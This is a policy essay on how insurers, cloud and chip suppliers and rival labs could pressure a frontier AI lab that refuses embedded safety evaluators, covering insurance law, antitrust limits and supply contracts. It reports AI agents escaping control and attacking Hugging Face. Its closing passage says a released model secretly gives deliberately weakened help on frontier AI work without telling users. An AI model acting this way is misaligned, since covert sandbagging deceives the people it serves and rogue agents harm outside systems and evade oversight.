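Frontier labs can't buy nearly enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that its prospectus warns a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. A holdout would not stand out for being underinsured, because labs that admit evaluators are underinsured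 too.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

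California is suing under its unfair competition law, arguing that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading, and under public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. It wants civil penalties and a court order that OpenAI change its practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the independent reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

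OpenAI probably can't pass much of this cost to an insurer. A California statute, reproduced by FindLaw, forbids insurance for fines, penalties or restitution in unfair competition suits by the attorney general. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that under this statute an insurer did not even have to pay for its policyholder's legal defence, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Adir International, LLC v. Starr Indemnity and Liability Co* (2021). The court also rejected partial cover for the part of the suit that sought an injunction, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted.

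The statute doesn't mention nuisance, but a second California rule could defeat that cover too. The state's code, published on Justia, makes insurers liable for a customer's negligence but not for its wilful acts. In 2022 a state appeals court used this rule to deny ConAgra insurance for its share of a lead paint clean-up fund, because its predecessor had promoted the paint for homes while knowing the danger. California alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and if the state proves it, OpenAI's insurers can argue that the rule applies to them too.

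Insurers have little money at stake in a suit like this, so they have little reason to prevent the next one. The lab itself would have to pay any penalties, and that threat is probably a better deterrent than a loss it could insure. Insurers can normally cover private negligence claims, however. Hugging Face, for instance, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. Cover for such claims might still depend on how a policy defines "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

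### Insurers as private regulators

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues for relying on insurers. Trout works for AIUC but did the underlying research before joining. Fire insurers in 18th-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick, and car insurers later paid for crash ratings. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Insurers took part in large improvements, but these examples don't show how much of the improvement they caused, since machines and factory management were also changing.

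Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American traffic deaths from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider car insurance coverage led to more deaths. Trout accepts this risk but argues that insurance still helps when customers had too little reason to be careful before they were insured. For example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the protection to every house. Frontier labs also have too little reason to be careful, because they are racing one another and could go bankrupt before paying for the worst disasters.

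The main case against insurance requirements comes from *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. They argue that insurers tried to play this role in cybersecurity for more than two decades and largely failed. Few laws made companies report ransomware or espionage, so insurers had poor data on both. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

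Trout replies that every new risk lacks data, and that an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. That is a good answer for a chatbot already on sale, but a weaker one for models inside a lab that won't let the insurer test them. Even a willing lab's tests can miss a dangerous model, as Anthropic's did with Hacker-Opus.

Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed how a company had set up its defences, and more intrusive checks risked driving customers to competitors. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most premiums therefore depended on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined more than 235 cyber policies filed with state regulators and found that many insurers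 priced by simple formulas based on a company's size and industry, though the more sophisticated ones also adjusted for security.

The evidence has improved since then. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their later claims, and found that automated "hardening", which applies secure settings across a company's systems, had the strongest association with fewer incidents. This suggests that claims data can help insurers choose what to require, though it doesn't prove that hardening prevented incidents, since companies that harden their systems may be more careful in other ways. According to Trout, insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that even crude premiums discourage risk, because they rise with a company's activity. But if premiums depended only on activity,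 a holdout would pay the same as a compliant developer of the same size.

Insurers have sometimes made security worse. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others, and found that lawyers who managed the response to a breach often discouraged written findings that might later help a plaintiff. This protects the insurer's money but keeps the victim from learning what went wrong. Trout concedes this and thinks only transparency rules and clearer liability would fix it.

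Correlated losses are the hardest problem. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and rarely much more. If all 10,000 use the same model and a single defect would affect them all, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Insurers limit how much of this risk they accept, so they have less incentive to prevent the largest catastrophes, as Weil conceded. An insurer with a $300 million limit owes the same amount whether a disaster causes $300 billion in damage or half that.

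Trout argues that insurers with a lot at stake in a rare disaster work hard to prevent it. American nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, which was much closer to the truth than the government's estimate of one in 20,000 years. That may have been partly luck, since there have been so few accidents to check against. Trout acknowledges that insurers don't currently want to cover AI catastrophes, and so proposes that labs form a mutual and insure one another, as nuclear utilities do, but a holdout could decline to join.

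CSIS reasonably concludes that cyber insurers priced risk without reducing it because they never built tools to see inside their customers' security. Insurers could do better with AI if labs let assessors in, but a holdout is by definition the lab least likely to do so. The CSIS study received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers.

### When paying its own losses is cheaper

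OpenAI reportedly has insurance with a $300 million limit. If the annual premium were 5% of the limit, a lab with the same coverage would pay $15 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If those commitments ran for ten years, they would average $80 billion a year. The premium would be less than 0.02% of that, and Anthropic would spend $300 million on computing in under a day and a half.

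Now suppose the insurer demands embedded evaluators and the lab refuses, so it loses its cover. The lab saves the $15 million premium but has to pay its own claims, which it expects to average $9 million a year, and bear uncertainty it would have paid perhaps another $10 million to avoid. Going uninsured therefore costs it the equivalent of $4 million a year. If admitting evaluators and fixing what they find would cost $20 million, the lab saves $16 million by refusing. If compliance would also delay a model by a month and cost $1 billion in profit, losing insurance would hardly affect the decision. These figures are invented and leave out the accidents that compliance would prevent, which a lab focused on the race may discount anyway.

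Customers who require proof of cover can make holding out less profitable, because a lab without cover loses their orders. If the lab makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, losing $40 million of orders a year would cancel the $16 million it saved. In the case with the delayed model, it would have to lose about $2.5 billion of orders before compliance cost less.

Denying insurance to a rich holdout would probably have almost no effect on its training. Insurers could moderately hurt its sales by setting conditions on its business customers' coverage, but only as those policies come up for renewal, usually once a year. "Surplus lines" insurers, which take on unusual risks, could start sooner because they mostly don't have to file new policy wording with state regulators first, as ordinary insurers generally do.

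### The antitrust exemption and its limits

Insurers have more freedom to cooperate than labs do. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance, and Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The act exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that state law regulates it. This lets insurers pool data on losses, for example, which small insurers need to set prices. The exemption does not cover "boycott, coercion, or intimidation".

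Courts decide whether a practice is part of the business of insurance by asking whether it spreads risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it involves only insurance companies. At least the last of these factors would count against an agreement between insurers and AI labs to deny coverage to a holdout lab.

The boycott exception protects customers as well as competitors. In *St. Paul Fire & Marine v. Barry* (1978), Rhode Island doctors alleged that their malpractice insurer had reduced its coverage and that its three competitors had agreed not to sell to its customers on any terms. The Supreme Court held that such an agreement would be a boycott.

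The Supreme Court drew a finer distinction in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), which involved the same ISO that now publishes the AI exclusions. Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs alleged that large insurers wanted ISO to narrow its standard liability policy, in part by removing cover for pollution. When ISO resisted, the insurers allegedly recruited reinsurers, which insure other insurers, to refuse business written on wording the insurers disliked. ISO then changed its forms.

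Justice Scalia, writing for a majority on this question, held that companies do not boycott anyone merely by agreeing to insist on certain contract terms, but that they do if they also refuse unrelated business to force the target to accept those terms. Some claims survived because the plaintiffs had alleged such refusals. The defendants later settled and agreed to changes that reduced insurers' control of ISO.

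Under this test, insurers could probably agree on a standard exclusion for losses caused by labs without embedded evaluators, if state law regulates the wording. They could not agree to refuse to insure the holdout's buildings and vehicles until it let evaluators in. An agreement not to insure the holdout on any terms would be close to the Rhode Island case.

The Act does not protect insurers from state antitrust law. Many labs are in California, where voters ended the state's exemption for insurers in 1988. The European Union let its exemption for insurers lapse in 2017. Insurers might also withdraw before a court rules, as members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance began to do before anyone had sued them. It is safer for ISO to publish an optional form and for each insurer to decide alone whether to use it.

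### What a compliant developer can do

A compliant developer should stay out of insurers' decisions about a particular rival, but it can give insurers better information. In July 2026, a report by 37 authors, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, recommended a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at the federal standards agency NIST, modelled on the one for aviation. A lab could start sooner by giving its incident records to an independent body that insurers trust. Useful records would show what an agent did, how long it took anyone to notice, which safeguard stopped it and how much the repair cost. They should also include near misses, because large losses are still rare. OpenAI's records of its 80 or more losses of control would be a valuable first contribution, but California is using that number against the company, which may deter other labs from sharing their own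 records. Anonymity and a delay before publication would help, though plaintiffs could still demand a lab's own files in court.

Labs can share their tests, and insurers could compare developers using a common test of whether their monitoring catches harmful agents, if outside experts maintain the test and no lab can tailor it to its own models.

The developer can also be the first to accept insurance terms that depend on audits. It could ask a specialist insurer for a $50 million policy that lapses if embedded evaluators lose access or a quarterly report doesn't appear. That much coverage would matter little to a company with Anthropic's resources, but the policy would give other insurers wording to copy and a starting price. A holdout could then no longer say that such terms are unworkable.

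Finally, a developer can require companies that resell its models or build products on them to carry insurance. This reaches a holdout indirectly, because many of these companies use several labs' models. If the contract requires a policy that covers all of a partner's AI products, and an insurer that checks each model's developer, the insurer will have to check the holdout too. The developer should set this condition on its own, without telling partners to drop anyone. It should accept a policy from a captive insurer only if an outside assessor has made the same checks, and keep the required limit low, perhaps $5 million, so that small partners can afford it.

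## Cloud and chip supply contracts

A rich lab can go without insurance, but it can't train a model without computers. Most of its computing also goes to research and development, the work that outsiders find hardest to observe. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A supplier that stopped serving a lab could therefore interrupt the training and internal use of the lab's models.

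A lab buys accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models, such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). It rents data-centre capacity, either a building with power and cooling or ready-to-use machines from a cloud company. It also pays cloud companies to host its finished models for customers.

The supplier's power depends on the type of contract. A chip maker can't take back a chip it has sold, and a landlord usually needs a breach of the lease before it can evict a tenant. A cloud company keeps control of its machines and can block an account within minutes. Its contract normally includes an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may not do and when the company can suspend service.

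### What the published terms forbid

A lab could train a dangerous model in secret and turn away every evaluator without breaking the acceptable use policies of Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud or Microsoft's general policy. Amazon's policy prohibits customers from breaking the law, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence or other serious harm, promoting child sexual exploitation, attacking computer systems or sending spam. Google's list is longer and includes distributing viruses and probing Google's services for weaknesses. Microsoft's policy prohibits much the same conduct.

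A holdout lab would probably break its cloud provider's usage policy if its agents attacked someone. The AWS policy bans violating the security of any network or computer, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the agents ran on AWS. Google's policy mentions unauthorised access only to Google's own services, but its ban on illegal activity may cover other attacks. The customer agreement AWS published in June 2026 lets AWS suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to any third party.

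After such an attack, AWS could also look into the lab's safety practices. When AWS judges whether a customer broke the policy, it may consider the customer's processes for preventing banned activity. The AWS service terms also require customers to give AWS any information it reasonably requests to verify compliance. But neither provision requires a lab to monitor its agents.

AWS can end its agreement with an ordinary customer for any reason with 30 days' notice, and can change the agreement by posting a new version. If it suspends a customer wrongly, the agreement caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months and rules out claims for lost profits. The cap might not hold against an antitrust claim. AWS kept its right to suspend for a material breach in the version dated 14 August, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Google widened its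 grounds for suspension in a revision that ConductAtlas detected in September (*Change record*, 2026).

Frontier labs negotiate their own contracts, and most of the text is secret. A lab that promises to spend tens of billions of dollars is unlikely to accept a contract that the provider can end without cause on 30 days' notice. Cloud companies' published terms are still a useful guide to what they think they need to control, and those terms do not yet cover the development of dangerous models.

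### A clause on how a lab develops its models

Cloud companies already restrict some kinds of computing that are perfectly legal. AWS customers may not mine cryptocurrency, for example, without its prior written approval. A supplier could treat large-scale AI development in the same way, and use the safety clause set out earlier, with its list of assessors and its appeal panel, as the condition for approval. In plain words, and again with illustrative numbers, the supply contract might read:

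> The customer needs our written approval to use more than 50 megawatts of our capacity to train frontier models or run them internally. We will give approval for as long as the customer has a current report from an assessor on the agreed list. If the customer fails the safety standard, we will deliver no additional capacity. If it has not corrected the failure within 30 days, and has lost any appeal, we may suspend training and internal use, but for another 90 days we will keep hosting products already on sale. If the customer's models are attacking outside systems, we may immediately isolate the machines involved. We will reconnect them within 72 hours unless an assessor confirms that the danger continues. The customer's minimum payments continue during a suspension, less whatever we earn by renting the capacity to others. We may not use that capacity for our own models.

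The 90-day period protects hospitals and other customers that have built the lab's products into their work. Existing service continues during an appeal, except that attacking machines can be isolated, because an attack could be over in hours while the appeal could take weeks. The ban on using the capacity for the supplier's own models removes one reason a competing supplier might have to find the lab in breach.

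The supplier would need to distinguish training and internal use from hosting products. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could do much of this without reading a customer's data, using information they already hold, such as how many chips the customer has reserved, how it has connected them and how heavily it uses them. The distinction has become harder to draw as labs have moved towards training methods in which a model generates large amounts of text, because generating that text looks much like serving customers. A lab could also disguise its work, so the assessor inside the lab should confirm what each group of machines is for.

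### Who supplies whom at the end of 2026

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Oracle and Microsoft are each due to supply about $300 billion of the total, and Amazon $248 billion. These figures are maximum values over many years, and some of the capacity doesn't exist yet. Published totals for Anthropic range from $475 billion, which covers only cloud services, to $900.9 billion, which includes leases that haven't started.

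The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives an earlier count of Anthropic's deals. *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a summary in Chinese by 龙, breaks the deals down by supplier. Amazon and Google together provide 11 gigawatts for more than $300 billion over about a decade. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Microsoft is to receive at least $30 billion, and the smaller cloud companies Lambda and Nscale $80 billion.

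| Developer | Where its computing comes from | Who could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mostly from Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon | Its cloud suppliers |
| Anthropic | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google, with some data centres of its own on the way | Its cloud suppliers |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, plus $65.2 billion of rented computing | Chip makers, slowly |
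| xAI | Data centres that it and its parent SpaceX own | Chip makers, slowly |
| Microsoft | Mostly its own data centres, plus $70.9 billion of rented computing | Chip makers, slowly |
| Google and Amazon | Their own data centres, partly with chips they design | The factories that make their chips |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX develop models and also sell computing power to other labs. Oracle and CoreWeave sell computing power but don't compete with them in developing frontier models.

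A cloud company would have the most leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed both of the autumn's declarations. Google, Meta and xAI stayed out of the Paris Call, but they mostly own their data centres, so a cloud company that made the Paris Call a condition of service would have little leverage over them. It would have much more leverage if the standard were continued access for embedded evaluators and OpenAI or Anthropic later withdrew that access.

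In one case, the holdout has leverage over a lab that signed the Paris Call. Anthropic signed it but rents part of its computing from SpaceX, which refused to sign and could cut off that supply.

AI developers that rent computing power are trying to depend less on their existing suppliers. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), and in July it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of chip capacity from Nvidia's competitor AMD (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that this opened the way for OpenAI to make deals with Amazon and other cloud companies.

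### Parler, an Israeli military unit and Anthropic

The fastest precedent for a cloud provider cutting off a customer is from January 2021. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, that it would suspend service the next day. Google and Apple removed Parler's app from their stores at about the same time. AWS said that it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence to Parler over several weeks, and that Parler could not moderate such content effectively.

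Parler sued on 11 January, alleging breach of contract and a conspiracy with Twitter, and asked the federal court in Seattle to make AWS restore its service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later. Parler had not denied that the posts broke AWS's rules, and its contract allowed AWS to suspend its service immediately for such violations. Rothstein called the evidence of a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight". Parler came back online in mid-February with a smaller host.

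AWS won because it had a written rule and a record of warnings, and because Parler couldn't show that AWS had acted with anyone else. A cloud company that cut off a holdout lab would need the same things, and currently it lacks the rule. A lab would also find it much harder than Parler to switch providers. Parler needed ordinary servers, which many companies sell, but a lab that lost a gigawatt of advanced chips would have to seek capacity that other customers have mostly reserved, or wait a year or more for a new data centre.

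Microsoft's case took longer and had a narrower result. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

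Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. This suggests that a supplier can establish some violations from billing and usage records alone. But an earlier review by Microsoft had found no evidence of a violation, and the company reopened the question only after a leak to the press. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted. A lab that expected to lose its service could copy its models out just as quickly, though it would still need somewhere to run them.

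In May 2026, the frontier lab Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX. In posts collected by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Elon Musk said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to find out how they made sure that Claude was good for humanity, and had been impressed. He wrote that SpaceX would supply computing to AI companies "taking the right steps" and could reclaim it from Anthropic if the lab's AI harmed humanity. The press release did not include this condition (Fortune, 2026).

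Musk's condition is close to the kind of refusal that *Colgate* protects, because it is a unilateral policy announced in advance. It is a poor safety standard, however, because "harm humanity" gives Anthropic no test that it could pass, and the head of a competing lab would judge whether Anthropic had met it.

SpaceX may not need the condition. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that SpaceX's regulatory filing described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by that right to cancel. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as adding that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". If SpaceX did take the machines back, outsiders could not easily tell whether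 it wanted to prevent harm or train its own models. In October, Anthropic still listed SpaceX among its four largest cloud suppliers.

### What a refusal would cost the supplier

Most of the big contracts have years left. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. These include deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require Anthropic to pay a minimum even if it doesn't use the computing capacity. Nobody has published the cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts.

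"Non-cancellable" here restricts the customer, but Anthropic may still end each of those three deals if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. Suppose a lab owes a cloud company at least $12 billion a year for ten years. If the cloud company suspends the lab's service for three months under a clear safety clause, the lab still owes $3 billion for that period, less whatever the cloud company earns from other customers. If it suspends service without a contractual ground, the cloud company is in breach and could lose the whole $120 billion. A cloud company with no safety clause would therefore be very reluctant to suspend a lab over a disagreement about evaluators.

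Suppliers usually can't add a safety clause to a signed contract without the lab's consent, but they can ask for one when the lab signs a new contract or amends an old one, which happens regularly. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of commitments that Anthropic signed or amended after June 2026. A lab that urgently wants another gigawatt of computing capacity would find it hard to refuse a condition its competitors have accepted. Suppliers have the most leverage while computing is scarce, because they can rent the capacity to someone else. In a glut, they would probably drop the condition to fill their data centres.

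Suppliers that don't compete with AI labs are often the least able to afford losing a customer. Oracle doesn't compete with frontier labs, so a court would have little reason to suspect its motives for cutting one off. But all $300 billion that AIStockWire counts for Oracle comes from OpenAI, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. CoreWeave got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. Google and Amazon could survive the loss of any one lab, but a holdout would accuse them of removing a competitor if they cut it off.

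The ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft in October 2025 made a similar accusation. Their *Class Action Complaint* alleged that a secret agreement let Microsoft control the supply of computing to OpenAI, its direct competitor, and that this raised ChatGPT's prices. They said that during a price war in February 2025, ChatGPT cost 100 to 200 times as much as its competitors for the same amount of text. They wanted triple damages and an injunction that could require Microsoft to sell or separate its generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

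Microsoft argued at a hearing in April that the ChatGPT subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The later dismissal of their antitrust claim is mildly encouraging for suppliers because it suggests that a lab's customers may struggle to sue over restrictions on the lab's computing. It is weak evidence of how a suit by the lab itself would fare, especially against a supplier with monopoly power.

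### Pressure through chips

Meta and xAI own their data centres but still need new chips, mostly from Nvidia. If Nvidia stopped selling to one of them, that lab's existing machines would keep running. Suppose a holdout and its main rival each have 2 gigawatts of capacity and have been doubling it every year. After a year without new chips, the holdout would still have 2 gigawatts while the rival had 4, and after two years the rival would have 8. The holdout would fall behind, but it could keep training through the 6 to 12 months that worried Amodei. It could also get chips from AMD, or from Google, which agreed in April to supply Anthropic with several gigawatts of TPUs.

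A chip maker can attach conditions to a sale, as Nvidia did in 2017 when it changed the software licence for its GeForce gaming cards to forbid their use in data centres. A chip maker might also license the software for its AI chips only to developers that admit evaluators. Enforcing such a condition would be hard once the buyer had the chips and a working copy of the software. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells it, so the seller has to rely on its contract, which doesn't bind someone who buys the chip second-hand.

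A holdout could get around a supplier's refusal by renting Nvidia chips from one of dozens of small cloud companies or buying through an intermediary. Governments have trouble preventing such workarounds even with criminal penalties. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had uncovered a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips to China and other destinations. A frontier lab needs so many chips in one place that it would struggle to hide them from a supplier that checked, but a supplier that only wants to avoid blame may not check carefully.

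TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of these chips, including Google's, so in theory it could restrict any American lab. In October 2024 it stopped supplying the Chinese firm Sophgo after researchers found a chip it had made for Sophgo in a Huawei processor. American export controls forbid TSMC to supply Huawei, so it was obeying the law. TSMC depends on the trust of chip designers that compete with one another, so it is very unlikely to start judging their customers' safety practices on its own.

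Private refusals would have even less effect inside China, where export controls already limit what Nvidia can sell and the government promotes domestic chips, especially Huawei's. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of the Nvidia chips still available to them. The *Financial Times* reported the same year that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. Chinese chip factories have had more than a year to improve since then. Foreign suppliers have more influence over the Nvidia machines that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, because the data-centre operator can check who the customer is and switch the machines off.

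## Refusing access to one's own models

A lab that owns its data centres can ignore a cloud company's conditions, but its engineers may still want to use a rival's model. A compliant developer can cut off their access to its models within days, and the *Colgate* doctrine generally protects that refusal if the developer acts alone.

### What a rival gains from access

The rival's staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and look for bugs. The rival can also train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so disputes arise only when a company uses somebody else's model without permission. A company can also build the model into products it sells, as Microsoft does with Claude in some of its Copilot assistants.

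The rival's engineers work more slowly from the first day without the model's help with code. Losing the model's answers as training data affects only later models, since the rival keeps the answers it has already collected. The rival may also lose customers if it can no longer resell the model, but this would not directly slow its training.

### What the published terms allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, or from reselling Claude without approval. Anthropic may ask customers to prove who they are and explain what they are doing. OpenAI and Google have similar terms, but their bans cover competing models rather than every competing product.

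| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | No competing products, services or models | No use of outputs to develop competing models | No use of the service to develop competing models |
| Location | Supported countries only, and no companies under Chinese control | Supported countries only, which exclude mainland China | Supported countries only, which exclude mainland China |
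| Ending access | 30 days' notice without a reason, or immediate suspension for a suspected breach | Suspension for serious breaches or a credible risk of harm | At any time, for any reason |

None of these rules depends on how safely the customer develops its own models. A lab that admits embedded evaluators and a lab that refuses them are equally forbidden to build a competitor with Claude, so the holdout gains nothing by complying. To turn access into a lever, a developer would have to offer compliant rivals something that its standard terms withhold. The offer might read:

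> Another frontier developer may use our models for its internal engineering and resell them in its products as long as it has a current report from an assessor on the agreed list. If the report lapses, we will end both permissions after 30 days, but the developer may still use our models to test their safety and to repair its own systems. We will restore the permissions within seven days of a new report. No developer may train its models on our outputs.

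### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose most of its direct access to Claude. Windsurf's coding program let users choose among several models, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for Claude capacity through other suppliers and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. In July, the OpenAI deal collapsed, another start-up bought Windsurf, and Claude soon returned to the program.

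Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's own access, and the news came out on 1 August. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic had found OpenAI's engineers using its coding tool, Claude Code, while preparing to release GPT-5. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this "industry standard", according to The American Bazaar, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so the cut-off can't have delayed it much.

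In January 2026, xAI's staff reportedly lost the use of Claude inside Cursor, another coding program. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told them in a leaked memo that their productivity would suffer, but that the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding models. The memo is useful evidence because it comes from the company that lost access, and it suggests that a cutoff does lower productivity at first but that part of the harm is temporary.

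All three cut-offs protected Anthropic's business, and none followed a failed safety test. But they show that a lab can cut off access quickly, restore it when the reason for the cut-off disappears, and still allow access for safety testing in the meantime.

### Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on sales to China to cover companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms. Anthropic has cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as its reason for keeping Claude out of China (The Hacker News, 2026). An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the new rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

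Enforcing the ban has been difficult. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Alibaba had also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and research model designs. When Anthropic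 banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. They have some official support, since American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of similar conduct on 8 September. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, replied in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven. Fortune (2026) discussed the accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These points weaken Anthropic's moral position but don't explain the fake accounts.

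Nobody has measured how much the Chinese labs gained from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not show how much it has contributed to China's AI sector. Just Security reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and cites a view from the Brookings Institution that distillation may partly explain how they stay so close with much less computing power. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, blocking only some of the exchanges achieves little. Blocking 90% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left 15 million, almost as many as the combined total for the three labs in the February report.

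The China ban is also a poor precedent for pressing a holdout on safety. Anthropic excludes these companies because of where they are or who owns them, so a Chinese lab that admitted evaluators would still be excluded.

### Fable 5 and help with frontier research

Anthropic came closer to a refusal on safety grounds when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It disclosed in an accompanying document that Fable would give deliberately weakened help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models posed similar risks to its own but might lack comparable safeguards. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

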